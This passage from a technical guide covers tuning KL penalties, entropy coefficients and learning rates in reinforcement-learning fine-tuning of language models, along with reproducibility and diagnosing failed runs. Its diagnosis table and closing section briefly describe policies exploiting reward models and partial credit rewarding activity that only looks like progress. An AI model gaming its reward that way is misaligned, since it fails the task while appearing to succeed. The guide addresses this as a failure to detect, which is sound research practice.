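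At a configured β of 0.375, the effective coefficient was 3.0 times the configured value. On another task, choosing the next step in a physics problem, the factor was 3.5. The factor was close to 1 when β was at least 1.5, because a strong penalty puts the target close to the starting point. It was also close to 1 at β = 0.375 when each round had eight times as much training. The simplified formula agrees reasonably well. With s set to reproduce the factor of 3.0, it gives 1.04 for eight times the training and 1.25 for β = 1.5.

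A single factor described all the rounds of each run. With this factor, the ideal-policy formula's predicted changes in individual probabilities had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 with the actual changes on the two tasks. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so these results don't show whether one factor is enough for long reasoning. The factor must also be remeasured whenever the training set-up changes.

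### Details that rarely appear in papers

Less conspicuous details than the KL estimator or reward whitening can shift the coefficients too.

Two implementations with the same β can apply different KL penalties if they handle sampling temperature differently. At a temperature of 0.7, the code divides every logit by 0.7 before sampling, which makes likely tokens even likelier. It should do the same when it computes log-probabilities for training. If it doesn't, the difference in KL penalty between any two tokens is only 0.7 times what it should be, so a configured β of 0.05 acts like 0.035. Huang and colleagues informally tested leaving out this division in their 2023 reproduction of Ziegler and colleagues' code. The KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse, which is consistent with a weaker penalty.

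Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. Sampling from only the top 95% of the probability substantially lowered accuracy, and stricter limits lowered it further. For a given advantage, a token's gradient is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is 19 times as large for a token at 5% as for one at 95%. Top-p sampling removes many of the tokens with the largest gradients, and it reduces exploration, as a lower α does.

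Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a slightly different log-probability each time. Both reproductions by Huang and colleagues disable it. If dropout added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 5% of tokens would fall outside PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 before any update. The k3 estimator would also give a divergence of 0.005 nats per token between identical models, or 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. A controller with a target of 6 nats would then leave room for only about 1 nat of real change.

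The end-of-text rule gives a fixed score of −1 to any response that lacks the end-of-text token. Many projects also use this token as padding, which fine-tuning code usually ignores. According to Huang and colleagues, the model then doesn't learn to stop and often keeps writing after the summary is complete. If 90% of responses lacked the token, raising the score of finished summaries by one point would raise the average reward by only 0.1. The KL penalty would still apply to every response, so β would in effect be ten times larger relative to summary quality until the policy learned to stop.

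Padding can have little effect or ruin the output. Moving it from the right of the prompt to the left changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores by only 0.0005 points on average. But when Huang and colleagues passed token positions to a text-generation function that already calculates them, the generated text collapsed.

The same optimiser can behave differently in two software libraries. PyTorch and TensorFlow put Adam's small constant in different places in the formula. With the usual defaults, a constant of 10⁻⁵ is effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch than in TensorFlow at the first step, which allows larger early updates. In a test on identical data, PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far in KL divergence, and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens instead of 0.5%. The next KL penalty would have been 1.7 times as large. Rewriting Adam in TensorFlow's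 style removed the difference. The larger updates had little effect on the smallest GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL the KL divergence spiked, reaching 17.5 nats with one seed.

When computing variance, PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default, while TensorFlow divides by n. For a GRPO group of four answers, σ is therefore 15% larger in PyTorch, and so is the effective KL coefficient βσ.

### When sampling and training disagree

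Large projects often generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the training probabilities with another. Rounding and compression can make the two disagree slightly about the same weights. If q is the distribution that produced the samples and p is the training program's version of it, the average of the logged log-ratios is

average of log(p/π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀) − KL(q ‖ p).

The logged divergence is therefore too small by the size of the mismatch. Its average can be negative, which is impossible for a true divergence, so a negative average is a useful warning sign. A penalty based on these log-ratios has the same error.

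Song and Zhu found that one trained model gave different results depending on how they loaded it. When they kept the newly trained weights separate, its average reward was 0.765 and its entropy was 0.976 nats. When they merged those weights into the main model, the average reward was 0.753 and the entropy was 1.030 nats.

Verma advises suspecting the sampling program when training curves stop reproducing. He recommends measuring the KL divergence from the original 16-bit version after any change that speeds up sampling. He also describes a case where compression made a model send tokens to different sub-networks during sampling.

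### Settings that change each other's effects

Testing settings one at a time can be misleading about how they work together. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their puzzle tests under thirteen training recipes, for a total of 910 runs. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the model size, the KL penalty and whether they divided advantages by their standard deviation.

With a KL penalty of β = 1, a run needed about 50% more successful groups, and dividing the advantages had the same effect. A run with both changes needed about as many groups as a run with neither, although it would have needed 2.25 times as many if the two effects multiplied.

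Dividing only the reward by σ reduces the effective KL coefficient to βσ, which may partly explain why the penalty does less harm. It doesn't explain why the division also stops doing harm. The result comes from models of at most 85 million parameters and a penalty 25 times GRPO's early default, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to larger models.

Smaller experiments could easily miss effects of this size. Suppose runs of two recipes are each expected to produce 35 successful groups, but one recipe needs 1.5 times as many as the other to learn the skill. Its chance of learning the skill is then 31% instead of 49%. Reliably distinguishing those rates takes more than 100 runs of each recipe.

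Other settings mattered more. Lowering the learning rate or replacing Adam with plain gradient descent doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. The team could predict the results for settings between those they had tested, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes. Group size also mattered. In one test with the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

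### Noisy tests

The same trained model can score quite differently from one test to the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on the 2024 AIME problems and 13 on AMC 2023. The paper describes 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but the upper figure is more likely a range, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independently sampled answers can't be more than 9.1 points.

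They recommend averaging at least 10 runs, which would reduce a standard deviation of 9 points to about 3. But AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so even after averaging, a model that happens to suit those questions will look better than it is.

Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p by up to 8. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Published evaluations differ on several settings at once. In the paper's survey, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, response limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

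When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning were no larger than the starting model's own variation. That model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less left to gain. Reinforcement learning improved base models such as Qwen2.5-Math more, though the trained models often did worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO without a KL penalty, was consistently competitive.

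### Uneven tuning

A new method can also look better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), propose measuring how much a method depends on tuning:

sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each task − best average score with one setting for all tasks.

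Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, while setting B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Choosing the best setting for each task gives an average of 0.9. The best single setting is B, with an average of 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

One study tested PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. For each version, it tried 625 combinations of λ, the entropy coefficient and the learning rates of the policy and value networks. It ran each combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

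All three methods of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. Ordinary whitening raised the score more than sensitivity, so the best single setting improved too. The other two methods divide advantages by the range between high and low percentiles of the returns. They raised sensitivity more than the score, so the best single setting did worse than in plain PPO. A researcher testing either of these two methods would therefore report an improvement only after tuning for each robot.

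This matters for the entropy coefficient because supporters of normalisation had expected normalisation to make a good α easier to find across tasks. The study has no KL penalty and doesn't vary c₁, but the same measure would work for both. Adkins and colleagues also count how many settings must be tuned separately for each task to reach 95% of the best score. For some versions of PPO, tuning three of the four settings worked about as well as tuning all of them.

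### What a repeatable report has to include

Since the same number can have different effects in different set-ups, a report needs to describe everything that changes how a coefficient acts.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Spread of rewards on the reference model's responses, and any normalisation | Sets the units of β and α |
| KL estimator, its placement, and sums or averages over tokens | Changes the pull of the penalty |
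| Learning-rate schedule, number of steps, passes per batch and optimiser constants | Determine how close the run gets to its ideal policy |
| Sampling temperature, top-p, length limit and end-of-text rule | Change which responses the policy can learn from |
| Software versions and numerical precision for sampling and training | Can make the two sets of probabilities disagree |
| Number of seeds, what each seed changes, and every failed run | Shows how much of a result may be luck |
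| Settings tried for each method, including the baseline | Reveals uneven tuning |
| Test settings, number of test runs and how the checkpoint was chosen | Allow a fair comparison of scores |

Curves of reward, divergence, entropy and response length matter as much as the settings, because they show how the coefficients affected training. Huang and colleagues released the logs and final models for every seed, so anyone can see how far the two failed runs drifted.

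Having the original code may not be enough to reproduce a result. By the time of the 2023 reproduction, OpenAI had lost part of the data behind Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, and the original program ran only on eight GPUs of one particular type. Using replacement data, the reproduction team matched the learning curves for writing style almost exactly. On summarisation, the reward rose, but the team had trouble reproducing the original models' tendency to copy well-chosen sentences.

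The number of processors also belongs in the report, because OpenAI's program calculates a separate seed for each processor from the main seed. The same main seed therefore produces different responses on four processors than on eight.

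## Published settings and how practitioners tune them

Runs published in 2026 use KL coefficients (β) from 0.001 to 0.1, while most set the policy's learning rate close to 10⁻⁶. Adam removes most of the effect of the loss's scale on the learning rate, but the right β still depends on the scale of each project's reward. A learning rate from another project is therefore a safer starting point than a β from another project.

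### Settings from 2024 to 2026

Two older reference points are InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for short continuations. Newer runs cover a wider range of tasks. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains models of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO and learned reward models. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains Llama 3.2 models on scientific argumentation with GRPO. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains agents that search a knowledge graph, and *Learning What to Remember* (2026) trains a model to keep a useful memory of long documents. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trains models on tasks that combine several steps. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu and Yu, 2026) trains a vision-language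 model to tell real faces from photos, replays and masks.

| Run | Year | KL coefficient | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 0.05, in the reward | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 2025 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 2026 | 0.001, fixed | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | 2026 | Adaptive, target 6 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
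| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 2026 | Adaptive, 0.02 to 0.15 | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Clearing the FoG* | 2026 | 0.03, k3 in the loss | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Learning What to Remember* | 2026 | 0.001, in the loss | 10⁻⁶, falling to 10⁻⁷ |
| *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* | 2026 | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Yu and Yu | 2026 | 0.1, in the loss | 10⁻⁶ |

For the other two coefficients, Huang and colleagues set c₁ to 0.1, and *Learning What to Remember* uses no entropy bonus.

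Reinforcement learning needs a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, but the size of the reduction varies between projects. The policy's learning rate is a quarter of the fine-tuning rate in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, a tenth in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* and a thirtieth in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*.

### Why one run's β does not suit another

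The best β can differ a thousandfold within one project. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* penalises drift on 512 stored maths prompts while the model trains on chat. The best β was 1 with the KL divergence's arguments swapped and 0.001 with them in the usual order. Since 0.001 was the lowest of the three values tried, a smaller one might have worked better.

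The strength of the KL penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Yu and Yu divide each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so their β of 0.1 penalizes each nat of KL divergence by 0.1 standard deviations of reward. In Huang and colleagues' runs, a β of 0.05 came to between 0.026 and 0.037 standard deviations per nat. By this measure, Yu and Yu's penalty is about three times as strong, although their β is only twice as large. The comparison is rough because Yu and Yu's standard deviation is within a prompt while Huang and colleagues' is across prompts, and the two projects apply the penalty in different places.

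Divergence targets are also hard to compare. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* uses a target of 0.03, which is 200 times smaller than 6 nats, but if 0.03 is an average per token, a 200-token response at that target is also 6 nats from the reference model.

The controllers also differ in speed. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20% from its target, so β can rise from its minimum of 0.02 to its maximum of 0.15 in five updates. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues would need about 100 updates to make the same change. If β reaches its maximum and stays there, the run is using a fixed β of 0.15, so the history of β is worth publishing along with its limits.

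Much of the text that agents process comes from tools. *Clearing the FoG* excludes tool results from both the policy loss and the KL term. Averaging the KL penalty over those tokens as well would change the effective strength of the same β.

### What to settle before β

Practitioners start with the data, because no coefficient helps if the rewards within a group never differ. According to Lambert, many reasoning projects sample the starting model about 16 times on each problem and keep only the problems it solves 20% to 80% of the time. Verma recommends the same range.

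The choice of starting checkpoint can matter too. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares five fine-tuned checkpoints of a Qwen model, with three seeds each. Checkpoints with higher entropy tended to do better after GRPO, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between starting entropy and the best chance of solving a problem within ten attempts. Single-attempt accuracy before GRPO had a correlation of −0.75 with the same measure, and the most accurate checkpoint, the usual choice, did worst.

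The paper flags a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, but claims only that the ordering should hold for other models. The accuracies ranged from 15.1% to 18.7% on a sample of 128. The standard error at that sample size is about 3 points, so the accuracies were barely distinguishable.

The learning rate comes next. For a new base model, Lambert suggests trying ten learning rates over a wide range, searching more finely around the best, then running several seeds of the best few settings. He also calls a larger batch one of the easiest ways to stabilise RLHF. Verma considers the learning-rate schedule and the clipping range the most sensitive settings. He recommends a learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for a 14-billion-parameter model, while Lambert's course gives 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Model size and task probably explain some of the difference. In *Irreducible Supervision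 Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ made an 8-billion-parameter model forget earlier skills.

Compute limits how much of this advice a team can follow. Lambert quotes accounts of training Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. Continuing their best reinforcement learning run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Most teams don't have enough compute to sweep β over full-length runs of this size, so they have to tune on smaller models or shorter runs. Shorter runs make β look less important than it is.

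Searches over β are accordingly small and cover quite different ranges. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* tries 0, 0.005 and 0.01, and attributes a falling reward to 0.01. Yu and Yu try 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2, and consider 0.04 too weak. de Langis and colleagues search for a starting value between 0.2 and 0.4, then let a controller adjust it.

The first of these searches ran only 11 of the 96 possible combinations of algorithm, model size, learning rate, β and task depth, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one setting. The run with β = 0.01 also had half the learning rate of the best run and a lower sampling temperature, so the penalty may not have caused its reward to fall.

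### Discarding runs and choosing a checkpoint

de Langis and colleagues discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because in their experience such runs tended to earn reward with repetitive text. Lambert's course gives a stricter guide. A healthy divergence rises gradually to between 2 and 5 nats, and anything above 10 is a warning.

Such limits suit short responses, since small changes of style over a long chain of reasoning can add up to more than 20 nats, perhaps without any harm. A cut-off in nats should therefore be stated with a response length, and reading some of the rejected text helps check the cut-off. Published results should also include discarded runs so that readers can tell how often the recipe fails.

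Training reward is a poor basis for choosing among the remaining checkpoints. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained on 321 prompts for five epochs, using rubric scores as the reward. Its average training score rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698. On 81 validation prompts, the score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The paper reports the step-25 checkpoint and notes that it was the best of ten tested on the same prompts, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

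The size of this selection effect depends on how noisy the test is. Lambert gives standard deviations for repeated tests of the same models, averaged over 14 models from the Olmo 3 project. The highest is 1.48 points, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has one of the lowest, at 0.22. The highest-scoring of ten equally good models would on average appear about 2.3 points better than it is on GPQA, but only 0.3 on MMLU. Testing the chosen model again on fresh samples removes this bias.

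What kind of model wins also depends on the test. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team preferred a checkpoint with better maths, coding and reasoning scores over the ones AI judges rated highest for chat.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports its searches more fully than most papers do. It plots reward gain against KL divergence for every run in its PPO, GRPO and DPO sweeps on two datasets, so readers can compare runs at equal divergence even if their β values differ. It also repeats the methods with five seeds. The main results show the runs with the highest reward gain, which is reasonable for studying optimisation but doesn't guarantee the best responses.

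### A small sweep with seeds

Yu and Yu varied β and the learning rate, then repeated their best setting with three seeds. The table gives error rates on two sets of face images unlike the training data. The error rate is the average of the share of fakes the model accepts and the share of real faces it rejects.

| Setting | LCC-FASD error (%) | MSU-MFSD error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.8 | 43.1 |
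| β = 0.04 | 28.0 | 43.2 |
| β = 0.1, first seed | 27.3 | 40.9 |
| β = 0.1, second seed | 27.7 | 40.4 |
| β = 0.1, third seed | 28.2 | 42.7 |
| β = 0.2 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| β = 0.1, learning rate doubled | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| β = 0.1, learning rate halved, steps doubled | 27.2 | 41.1 |

Yu and Yu conclude that the useful range of β is narrow, with 0.04 too loose and 0.2 too tight, but the variation between their own seeds makes this doubtful. On MSU-MFSD, the third seed at β = 0.1 did about as well as the single run at 0.2, and on LCC-FASD it did slightly worse than the run at 0.04. The average at β = 0.1 is 41.3% on MSU-MFSD, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so confirming a 1.5-point advantage over β = 0.2 would take about ten runs of each setting.

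The last row fits the simplified model of training length, in which only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters. Halving one and doubling the other kept the error within 0.2 points of the first seed's.

The paper also has two oddities. The text says that no seed matches the best run's 40.9%, although the second seed beats it. The printed clipping formula compares the policy with the reference model instead of the policy that sampled the batch, which is the usual comparison. If the code does the same, clipping also limits drift from the reference model, so limiting that drift depends less on β than in ordinary GRPO. Readers can check these points only because the paper gives the formula and every seed's score. That makes the sweep a good example of reporting, though it does not settle the best β.

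### Where the guides disagree

Verma says β should be at least 0.001, and warns that below this the policy drifts while its reward rises and its test scores fall. Lambert lists removing the penalty as common practice in reasoning models, because their rewards are harder to exploit and the runs are longer. The two have different rewards in mind. Verma's search agent had a reward with five components, several of which a policy could collect without answering the question, while most of Lambert's examples use answers that a program can check. Following Verma's advice also sacrifices little accuracy, since raising β from 0 to 0.001 in the AGPO experiments lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points.

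Practitioners also disagree about where to put the KL penalty. Lambert notes in his course that putting it in the loss, as GRPO does, keeps it from interfering with the advantages. Verma insists on putting k1 in the reward because k3 in the loss has a biased gradient. Both concerns are correct, but k1 in the reward avoids both problems if the code also drops GRPO's division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does.

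Lambert and Verma both recommend running several seeds, but for different reasons. Lambert does so partly because one seed may produce an unusually good model that a company can release. Verma asks for at least three so that a claimed improvement can be compared with the variation between runs. A paper that reports its best run should also report the average, as Yu and Yu do.

### Reading several curves together

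A single curve is rarely enough to identify a fault, because entropy falls in both healthy and collapsing runs, and longer responses can mean either better reasoning or padding. The table combines readings from reported cases.

| Readings | Likely cause | First adjustment | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL climb steeply, text becomes garbled or repetitive | The policy exploits the reward model | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then improve the reward model or raise β | Huang and colleagues' two failed 1-billion-parameter runs; de Langis and colleagues |
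| Reward peaks and falls, entropy falls, KL stays bounded | Too many passes over few prompts | Use the best validation checkpoint | *Autorubric* |
| Reward declines with β at the top of its range | The penalty outweighs the reward | Lower β and change nothing else | *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* |
| Entropy nears zero, responses shrink to a few tokens | Collapse under a rare reward | Measure the starting success rate, then add entropy control | Verma's first coding run |
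| Entropy is steady, reward declines | The loss favours some response lengths | Change how the loss averages over tokens | Verma's third coding run |
| Entropy is steady, reward stays flat | The tasks are too hard | Use easier tasks or a stronger model | Verma's sixth coding run |
| Response length jumps, accuracy drops suddenly | The entropy bonus is too large | Lower α | Zhang, Yuan and colleagues at α = 0.1 |
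| Explained variance is far below zero | The critic is untrained | Train the critic alone first | The *T1* run without warm-up |
| Responses shorten and accuracy falls soon after PPO begins | The critic undervalues early tokens | Pretrain the critic and use λ = 1 for its targets | Yuan and colleagues |

Verma describes two faults in which reward rises while test scores fall. They can be distinguished by when the gap appears. It is present from the first step when training and testing format the prompt differently, but takes 100 to 300 steps to appear when the policy drifts too far from the reference model.

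The policy loss is less informative than it seems. In GRPO, advantages average zero within each group, and every ratio ρ is 1 on the first pass over a batch. If the code averages over tokens within each response before averaging across responses, the policy loss on that pass is exactly zero, however well or badly the run is going. This supports Verma's warning that a loss near zero does not mean training has converged. Lambert's course, by contrast, describes a healthy policy loss as one that decreases.

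Lambert's book points out that many projects make only one update per batch, in which case no tokens can be clipped. A clipped share of 0% is therefore expected in those projects, although the course treats it as unhealthy. Tulu 3 used four passes per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. With several updates per batch, a share of 0% may mean that the code is using old log-probabilities where it needs current ones.

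Errors like that one can look like the effect of a badly chosen coefficient. Lambert's other examples include code that trains on the prompt's tokens or puts the reward at the wrong position. A broad knowledge test such as MMLU gives an early warning, because its scores hardly move in ordinary post-training. Lambert says that scores on such tests can drop by 10 to 20 points when something is badly broken. A drop of that size is a reason to read the code before changing β.

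### A diagnosis from start to finish

Verma's coding agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to fix bugs in real software projects and earned a reward only when the tests passed. In the first run, entropy collapsed and responses shrank to about four tokens. Four tokens are too few for a typical bug fix, so the low entropy did not come from confidence in good solutions, which would also lower entropy.

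For the second run he added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty. Entropy swung up and down, but the run did not fail. In the third run he strengthened both and adjusted the learning rate. Entropy stabilized but the reward declined, so low entropy could no longer be the main problem. He next suspected how the loss combines tokens.

Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives a 1,000-token response ten times the weight of a 100-token one. For the fourth run, Verma chose to average within each response first, which gives both the same weight. But each token of a wrong 1,000-token response then receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of a wrong 100-token response does, so a policy can reduce its per-token penalty by writing more.

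The fourth run also introduced partial credit. It produced the first steady reward signal, but the model soon overfitted. Verma responded by enlarging the training set to about 300 tasks, but the fifth run, with a constant learning rate, collapsed again around step 20. The sixth run had a lower, decaying learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, a β of 0.01 and a limit of ten turns per task. Training stayed stable, but the model learned nothing.

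After addressing entropy, the loss and the learning rate, Verma concluded that the bugs were too hard for a model of that size. Measuring the untrained model's success rate could have raised this possibility at the start, using less compute. If that model fixes 1% of the bugs, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from in those groups, but Verma warns that on very hard tasks it tends to reward activity that only looks like progress.

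Verma logged each run as a single change, but he made two changes in the second and fourth runs and at least four in the sixth. The sequence therefore shows how he narrowed the problem down, but it doesn't prove which change fixed what. He next planned to have a stronger model score the agent's own attempts token by token, which provides a training signal even when every attempt fails.
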